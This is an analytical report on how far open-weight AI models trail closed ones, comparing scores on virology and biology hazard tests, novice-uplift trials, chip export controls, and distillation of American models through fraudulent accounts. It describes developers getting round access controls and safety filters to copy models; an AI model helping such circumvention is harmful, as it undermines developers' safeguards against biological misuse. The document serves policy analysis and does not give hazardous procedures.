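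The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI testing body, covers models released up to October 2025 and puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, citing external data. AISI has run its own biology tests since 2023, but it published the results as a single line showing the best model so far, without naming models. Outsiders therefore cannot use the line to tell when an open-weight model reached a given level.

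The lag in biology may soon be easy to calculate. SecureBio has opened a public dashboard of its test scores, covering nine companies and more than three years. It combines scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's index. If the dashboard includes enough open-weight models, anyone could apply Epoch AI's lag calculation to it. SecureBio's announcement does not include that calculation.

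### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the biology test people quote most often in this debate. Its 322 questions describe a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio designed them to test practical knowledge that is hard to find through a web search. It chose methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, and left out overtly hazardous material. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question tests make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and the VCT is one of the three most common.

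Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten. Expert virologists average about 22%. A score of 40% is therefore much better than it would be on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

In the table, the closed models' scores up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous capabilities. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5's score in April 2026 on a pre-release version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. DeepSeek-R1's score comes from *Red Lines*. The other open-weight scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the American company's new open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others.

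| Model | Type | Release | Version of the VCT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | May 2024 | Full, with images | 19% |
| o1 | Closed | December 2024 | Full, with images | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | January 2025 | Text questions only | 38.6% |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | Full, with images | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | Full, with images | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | Full, with images | 52.0% |
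| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | April 2026 | Second edition, text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | June 2026 | Second edition, text only | 56.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | Second edition, text only | 50.5% |

These scores are not directly comparable, because the open-weight models answered only the questions without pictures. If they were comparable, R1 would rank ahead of every closed model available when it came out, and GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.5. Experts did as well on the text questions as on the full test, averaging 22.6%, but the text questions were probably easier for models. On AISI's own laboratory troubleshooting questions, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, but on questions that included images this took until mid-2025. o1 therefore probably scored higher on the text questions alone than its 35% on the full test.

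R1 was therefore probably close to o1 in virology when DeepSeek released it. If it was slightly better, it had no lag. If it was slightly worse, it lagged by about six and a half weeks, counting from 5 December, o1's release date on TakeOverBench, or by four months if OpenAI's September preview of o1 was already as good. This range is about the same as for R1's general lag.

CNAS goes further and suggests that Chinese systems may rival American ones in their usefulness for biological weapons. Its main number is R1's score, but one text-only score can't support that claim. It shows only that a downloadable model has outscored the average virologist on these questions since January 2025, when R1 was released.

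The newer scores are even harder to compare between open-weight and closed models, because SecureBio has changed the test. The second edition has 279 questions, of which 107 need no image, and experts average 21.1% on those 107. Nobody has published a closed model's score on them, so the results can rank open-weight models but can't show how far they trail closed ones. The ranking is also imprecise, because each question is worth almost one percentage point and GLM-5.2 leads Kimi K3 by about six questions.

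Kimi K3 got the same virology score as Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had published three months earlier, although K3 is far larger and was well ahead on the general indexes. Gains in coding and agentic work evidently did not carry over to virology. A lag estimated from a general index could therefore be off by several months in either direction for biology.

Closed models' progress on the VCT has also slowed. They gained 25 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, and 8 points in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5. No model on the TakeOverBench list beat o3 for seven months. The score that open-weight developers had to match barely changed during that time, as also happened after GPT-4, which is one more reason to expect a short lag on this test.

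### Three tests that both kinds of model have taken

Three other SecureBio tests of biological knowledge can be used to compare a closed model with open-weight ones. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying. World-Class Biology (WCB) asks for written answers to research problems that only a handful of specialists could solve. SecureBio ran all three on GPT-5.5, and Reflection AI ran them on thirteen open-weight models. Kimi K3 has the best or nearly the best open-weight score on each.

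| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Kimi K3 (weights July 2026) | Are the questions the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% | Probably. Reflection AI used the August 2025 edition |
| HPCT | 31% | 64.7% | 60% | Perhaps not. Reflection AI used a July 2026 edition |
| WCB | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% | Probably. Both versions have 96 questions |

K3 did better than GPT-5.5 on routine molecular biology. Moonshot published K3's weights 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so open-weight models took about three months to match GPT-5.5 on this test. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also passed GPT-5.5, with 59%, but the other eleven open-weight models did not. The next five all scored about 52%, so the lag would look considerably longer without the two newest large models.

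Refusals complicate this result. SecureBio reports that an older closed model, Claude Opus 4, did better than GPT-5.5 on the MBCT questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test. Its score on those questions may exceed K3's 59.3%, in which case a closed model reached K3's level 14 months before K3. But if Opus 4 refused the harder questions, its score means little. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes closed models look weaker than they are and so shortens the apparent lag, while leaving refusals out compares models on different questions. For assessing biological security, leaving them out is better because the question is how much ability the developer is holding back, but the score of a model that refused most of the test is not usable evidence either way.

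On the pathogen test, five open-weight models scored between 60% and 61%, about four points below GPT-5.5. The two organisations may have used different questions, and converting the gap into months would require an earlier closed model's score. All thirteen open-weight models scored above the expert reference of 31%, and the weakest scored 48.3%.

The lag is longest on World-Class Biology. K3, the best open-weight model, scored 47.9%, five points below GPT-5.5, which was not the strongest closed model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, refused roughly 16% of the questions and answered 63.2% of the rest correctly. Even if every refusal is counted as wrong, it got about 53% of the whole test right, more than K3. GPT-5.2 Pro was seven and a half months old when K3's weights appeared, so K3's release-day lag on this test was at least that long, and longer if an earlier closed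 model had also reached 47.9%.

Neither organisation calculated these lags, and both figures are less certain than they look. SecureBio and Reflection AI used different settings, and no model's score appears in both sets of results, so the two sets can't be checked against each other. This matters most for World-Class Biology, where other AI models grade the written answers. Reflection AI used a jury of three open-weight models, and a stricter or more lenient jury could shift the scores by several points. Reflection AI's jury would have to be much stricter than SecureBio's graders to account for the whole gap between K3's 47.9% and GPT-5.2 Pro's 63.2%.

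The contrast between the two tests is still plausible, because it resembles the pattern in cyberattack, where the lag was longer on the harder, longer tasks. Open-weight developers seem to catch up faster on knowledge common in textbooks and laboratory manuals than on problems that require combining rare knowledge. Results in one subject can also be a poor guide to results in another. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on building software exploits, but scored 37.5% on World-Class Biology, ten points below K3 and about level with several models from the spring.

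Reflection AI's comparison does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026. That model may have shortened the lag on any of these tests.

### Why a nearly mastered test hides the lag

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes two science tests. On FrontierScience, which OpenAI built from olympiad problems and research-style questions, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were 90% and 96%. Both tests mix biology with physics and chemistry, and CAISI did not report a separate score for biology.

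These results suggest a much shorter lag than the eight months CAISI estimated for the model overall, but FrontierScience does not separate strong models from one another. V4 Pro scored higher on it than Claude Opus 4.6 (72%), which was only eleven weeks old. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, also scored 74%, even though Opus 4.6 has about four times GPT-5.4 mini's odds of solving a task across CAISI's whole suite.

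This follows from the odds formula that CAISI uses. Suppose the closed frontier always has three times the best open-weight model's odds of solving a task, and that this corresponds to a constant lag. When the open-weight model solves 50% of tasks, the closed one solves 75%, a gap of 25 points. When the open-weight model solves 90%, the closed one solves about 96%, a gap of 6 points. At 97%, the gap is 2 points, although the lag is the same.

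Near the top of the scale, the scores of closed models released many months apart differ by a point or two, which is no more than the noise in the test. Chance therefore largely determines which of them an open-weight model matches, and so how many months behind it appears to be.

Many tests also have a ceiling below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. FrontierScience may be one of them. Across CAISI's whole suite, GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro solved 74% of the FrontierScience tasks, so at that ratio GPT-5.5 should have solved nearly 98%. It solved 79%, which is only 1.3 times V4 Pro's odds, compared with 2.7 times on GPQA-Diamond. Either GPT-5.5 is barely better than V4 Pro at science, or every model fails roughly a fifth of the tasks for reasons that have little to do with ability. The strong result of GPT-5.4 mini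 makes the second explanation more likely.

Several biology tests also have little room left at the top. Experts averaged 44% on AISI's troubleshooting questions, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 83%. In a computer-based SecureBio task, a model plans a piece of DNA in parts that fit together. When Reflection AI ran it, three of the thirteen open-weight models succeeded on every attempt, and eleven solved all ten problems at least once, so closed models can't show a lead on it. GPT-5.5 and all the open-weight models score below 65% on the VCT, the MBCT, the HPCT and World-Class Biology, so those tests still leave room to measure a lead.

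A test that models have nearly mastered can still be used to tell which abilities are already available. If an ability that a developer wants to restrict lies below the test's ceiling, downloadable models already have it, and the lag for that ability is over. The same is true of any fixed level that open-weight models have passed on a test nobody has mastered. On the pathogen test, open-weight models have passed the expert reference by a wide margin, so for that level of knowledge it no longer matters much whether they did so three or eight months after closed models.

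### What the scores stand for

All these tests measure answers given on a screen. Someone who wanted to misuse biology would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and would have to notice when a model's advice was wrong. Models that score lower are less dangerous only if higher scores lead to more success in the laboratory.

The best evidence on whether language models help novices with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks modelled on steps in virology work. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. Each group had about 76 people, and four of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%).

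Almost everyone in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference between them. The researchers therefore also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. Marshall and colleagues, whose organisation writes the tests that models pass easily, describe the result as an important gap between benchmark scores and what people can do in a real laboratory.

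The trial rules out a very large effect from mid-2025 models on people without training, but a smaller effect is possible. It did not test people who already had laboratory skills, who could probably make better use of good advice. It is also weak evidence about closed models released since. GPT-5.5 scored 8 points higher on the VCT than o3, the leading model on that test in mid-2025, but nobody knows whether that gain would make any difference in laboratory work. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

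The trial is more useful for judging open-weight models, because they have now reached the level of the models it tested. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models passed o3 in January 2026 and GPT-5 in April. If their lag in biology is similar, the open-weight models available in spring 2026 were about as good at biology as those Hong and colleagues studied, and would probably have helped novices about as little. The models released in July or later are stronger, and no published laboratory trial has tested them.

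AISI's results are less reassuring. It found that people without a scientific background who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, so this finding and the trial can both be right. AISI also reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers for the laboratory work, and the heavier users may have succeeded because they were more persistent.

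The only published comparison of novices using different open-weight models comes from Reflection AI. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a plan for a hazardous virology project, without doing any laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored each plan against a list of 14 requirements. Eight K3 users and nine Beam users scored zero. The K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group averaged 0.4, but one K3 user, who scored 56, accounts for about 85% of the K3 group's total.

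Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Its study can't establish this because it had no control group working without a model. The company also had a reason to find its own model safe to release. The many zero scores do suggest that most untrained people make no progress in five hours. The one high score matters more for security than the average, because an attack needs only one capable person. A study of 20 people can't show how rare such people are.

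Measuring how far open-weight models lag in biological danger would require a trial that gave one group a closed model and another an open-weight model, repeated as new models came out. Nobody has published such a study. It would be expensive, and the results would arrive months after the models did. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

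## What sets the length of the lag, and whether it will last

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, yet their best models have mostly stayed two to nine months behind, partly because the developers can learn from American models. In the autumn of 2026, the US government moved to cut Chinese developers' access to computing power, and American companies got better at stopping them from copying their models, so the lag will probably grow in 2027. The lag for open-weight models also depends on whether Chinese developers choose to publish the weights of their best models.

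### Computing power

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, but a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end capacity and China 14%, a ratio of just over five to one. American construction since then could explain part of the difference but probably did not triple the ratio, so the two estimates presumably count different things. Each developer's budget matters more for the lag than national totals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined.

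A tenfold disadvantage in computing power delays a developer but doesn't stop it, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given level of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, combines estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index and finds that the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. Its author expects a factor of about 20 in the coming year. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power reaches the same level 12 × ln *k* / ln *r* months later. The table applies this formula to three estimates of the American advantage.

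| American advantage | Requirement falls 16-fold a year | 20-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times | 7.2 months | 6.7 months | 4.9 months |
| 10 times | 10.0 months | 9.2 months | 6.7 months |
| 16 times | 12.0 months | 11.1 months | 8.1 months |

80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimate that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. That is slightly above the highest figure here and twice the actual lag of six and a half months. The formula is rough. It treats a developer's whole budget as if it went into one training run, when most of it goes to experiments. Some of the later models in MIRI's data probably learned from the outputs of earlier ones, so the yearly fall already includes some copying. Still, the formula suggests that even if export controls doubled the American advantage, the lag would grow by only two to three months.

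The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers still depend on them. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Some of these chips arrive legally, and smugglers bring in others. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing export licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, instead of presuming denial (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Chinese government then discouraged its AI companies from buying the H200, to protect domestic chipmakers. Those companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits.

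Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exporting these chips to third countries "for" a Chinese company, but left unclear whether renting out time on them counted. Data centres opened in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to meet the demand. In one 2025 case, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, to use on about 300 servers they had rented there.

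A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this channel. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence before it uses American chips to give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. If the Malaysian servers held the usual eight chips each, that job used about three times as much. Operators that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences it grants.

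US chip curbs and defences against copying may already be slowing two Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources, says that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But Reuters' source blamed the delay so far partly on American defences against copying, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect in the month the model was due, so it can't explain much of the delay.

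Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It normally puts out a major release every six months, and it expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

A longer interval between releases lengthens the current lag even if each new model is no further behind at release than the last. If a developer's models always arrive four months behind, lengthening the interval from six months to twelve raises the average current lag from seven months to ten. In practice, other developers release models in between, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months after K3.

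Chinese chips can't yet replace American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, will do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Memory is another bottleneck. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

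Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their training to Huawei's chips and will have a head start if American chips become scarce. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says 2027 will be critical for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but he also expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign controls over time.

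### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many chosen problems, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also describes using the stronger model to remove errors and duplicates from training data, and to grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Grading this way is valuable on tasks that are hard to mark automatically, such as rewriting a whole program. The stronger model runs on its owner's chips, which helps a developer that is short of them.

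In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS quotes an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the data set from which DeepSeek-R1 learned by imitation had 6.4 billion tokens. If the three companies split Lambert's total equally, each would have eight to twenty times as much, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims.

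In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers responsible. It attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba, all within three months. The twelvefold increase since February could mean more copying, better detection or both.

These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter export controls. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai points out that the February announcement also argued for controls on chip sales to China. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 was only 37 days old when Moonshot announced K3, but that may have been long enough to train on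 its outputs. Anthropic says that during an earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Neither side says how much distillation affects the lag. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Those two figures are consistent if the American computing advantage is 16-fold. The lag in the formula above depends on the logarithm of that advantage, so cutting it from 16-fold to fourfold halves the lag. By MIRI's rates, four times the computing power is worth four to six months.

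Epoch AI also guessed that distillation cuts the computing power needed by several times, but called its evidence patchy. Its best example is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI thinks that distillation cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage, partly because a model still needs large-scale trial and error of its own to learn to reason well.

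Others think distillation matters less. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls the impact of the operations that Anthropic described very mixed, and says most distillation is routine processing of existing data. Chan told a congressional committee that distillation improves a model only a limited amount, and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

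CNAS replies that skilled firms in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble to copy data if it didn't help. It also concedes that nobody can measure the effect precisely. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Half the gap is a reasonable guess, but the true share could be much smaller.

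American companies are making distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning from users, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. Reuters' sources say these measures have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. Such defences may matter more than they would have two years ago, because more of the progress now comes from the later stages of training, where distillation helps most. Qian quotes SemiAnalysis's estimate that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026.

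The defences also have gaps. A Chinese developer needs only one strong American model that is poorly guarded, and Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Cloud companies that resell access to American models promise their customers privacy, which can keep the models' developers from seeing the traffic. Once one Chinese developer has copied an ability into an open-weight model, the others can copy it from there.

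### Abilities that may not copy

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation passes on some abilities better than others. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. A model trained on that data would learn general knowledge, programming and agentic skills, but little about attacks. K3 fits this pattern, scoring near the frontier on general tests but much lower on exploits.

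The same could hold for biology, which American developers also filter. K3 did no better than its predecessor on virology despite large general gains. It beat GPT-5.5 on routine laboratory methods, which developers have little reason to block, but trailed it on specialist problems. If the filters caused this, restrictions on biology would slow the arrival of the same ability in open-weight models as well as keep dangerous answers from today's users.

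The uneven scores could also have other causes. CNAS notes that a developer with limited resources would put them into commercially useful skills first, which would produce the same pattern without any distillation. Specialist problems are also harder, and open-weight models trail further on hard tests in most subjects. GLM-5.3 is evidence against a strong form of the distillation explanation, because it made its large gain on exploits while the American filters were running. A developer that wants a blocked ability can apparently build much of it independently. No Chinese developer has announced a comparable effort in dangerous biology, and few customers would pay for it.

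### Whether Chinese developers keep publishing weights

Open release has suited Chinese companies because it brings them users they could not otherwise reach. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which free models spread quickly, developers elsewhere build on them, and the improvements lead to further adoption. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

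The strategy makes little money, though. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Alibaba has kept its largest model closed. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety testing and is now withholding GLM-5.4's for the same reason, with no end date. Baidu moved the other way, dropping its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's success.

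The Chinese government could decide the matter for all of them. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and, in the same speech, warned about the advance of AI (The Wire China, 2026). Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thinks that as open-weight models approach the cyber and biological risks of Claude Mythos, China may conclude, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release, especially openly (Shen, 2026). Witzke is interpreting Beijing's interests from outside and does not describe an actual plan.

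One company's decision can greatly change the open-weight lag. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. If Moonshot had sold it only through its own service, the best remaining open-weight model might have been Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. The lag would then have nearly doubled, although China's position against the United States would have been the same. Because Ergo is American, the public would still have strong open-weight models if Chinese companies turned to closed ones.

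### If American laboratories slow down

The lag also shrinks if closed developers pause. Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind and American companies pause for two months. A closed model that would have appeared in March now appears in May, and if open-weight developers still reach its level in September, the lag is four months instead of six. The wait for models already released does not change. The pause could shorten the lag by two months at most, and developers who copy American models would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy.

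A company that keeps building but postpones its releases shortens the public lag without giving up any of its lead over China. American companies could also speed up. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they will gain noticeably from using their own best models in research, and they can run far more copies of those models than a developer with fewer chips can.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, through export controls and measures against distillation, to leave room for a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from a lead of six to nine months, saying that "every month counts."

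Qian replies that nobody has said how large a lead is enough. When she asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, none had a clear answer, and she concluded from the policies they supported that they would always want a larger one. She also argues that China's engineers, electricity and data, which people cite when they expect it to win, would not change who leads during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China's extra electricity can't make up for the advanced chips it lacks.

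Amodei's limit can be right even if Qian is right about Washington. If the lead is six to eight months, a pause of one or two months fits well inside it, and nobody has to widen the lead first. But the room for a pause depends on the estimate. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was under two months behind when Moonshot announced it, which would leave almost no room. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 a month earlier would have allowed a pause of half a year. The relevant lead is also the one between countries, so it includes closed Chinese models and unreleased American models.

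### Forecasts

The published forecasts disagree mainly about whether Chinese developers will keep their access to American chips and models.

| Forecast | Source | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of up to nine months | Tom's Hardware | Defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back, from a starting lag of three to six months |
| Gap unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029 | Epoch AI | Export controls hold, and Chinese chip production grows slowly |
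| Chinese match for Claude Mythos "within months" | 80,000 Hours | The lag stays at about six months |
| Chinese match for Mythos Preview in March 2027 | scaling01 | The trends on Epoch's index up to July 2026 continue |
| Catch-up time halves with each new kind of model | SemiAnalysis | Rivals keep working out how each advance was made |

Tom's Hardware does not attribute its nine-month forecast to anyone, but the figure is plausible. If distillation halves what would otherwise be a 13-month lag, perfect defences against it would lengthen the lag from six and a half months to 13. Defences that undid only about 40% of distillation's effect would lengthen it to nine.

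Forecasts of when open-weight models will match Mythos depend on what counts as a match. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April, so with a lag of six and a half months, an open-weight model would have matched it by late October. That happened on some tests. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks from known flaws, and on the scale Raschka used, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview in general. Open-weight models are further behind on long attacks, and probably in specialist biology.

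SemiAnalysis sees the gap as a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead and the others work out how. Another halving would cut the catch-up time to 2.4 months, which seems unlikely while Chinese developers are losing both chips and training data.

The lag could easily exceed nine months. The first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's level came out on 1 September 2026. If no one publishes a better open-weight model before Kimi K4, and K4 slips to July 2027, the current lag will reach ten months. GLM-5.4, MiniMax's M4, DeepSeek's V4.1-Pro or another model could reset it sooner if it beats K3.1 Pro and its developer publishes the weights.

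## How to count the time that access restrictions buy

Adding the lag to a closed model's public release date gives an estimate of when its access restrictions will stop protecting. The release dates are in the developers' own documents, but the lag is harder to determine, especially for biology.

### When the restrictions began

Anthropic moved first, with an announcement that Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates to 22 May 2025. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous the model could be. All earlier Claude models had come out under AI Safety Level 2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4 was the first under Level 3 (ASL-3), according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 adds filters to block extended, step-by-step help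 with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are not meant to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the formula for sarin.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code by itself. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI classified as High in biological risk, which OpenAI defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. On 7 August, OpenAI gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5 (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). It still treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in August 2026.

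Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 crossed the High threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company was cautious because earlier models were already close to the threshold, each new one was slightly better, and small improvements would add up. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for the older o3, but it scored below the median expert on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols.

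These dates therefore mark when a company restricted an ability, which may have become dangerous later or not at all. If GPT-5 was too weak to help a novice, an open-weight model that matched it did no harm.

Anthropic's judgements became firmer in 2026. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 is the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model had probably crossed CB-1.

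On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with filters on biology and cyberattack requests, and a small group of approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters removed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a filter stopped a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

| Closed model | Restrictions began | Developer's judgement on biological weapons |
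|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Undecided; safeguards applied as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 7 August 2025 | High, as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | CB-1 probably crossed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | CB-1 crossed, CB-2 not |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | CB-1 crossed, CB-2 not |
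| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | CB-2 still not crossed |

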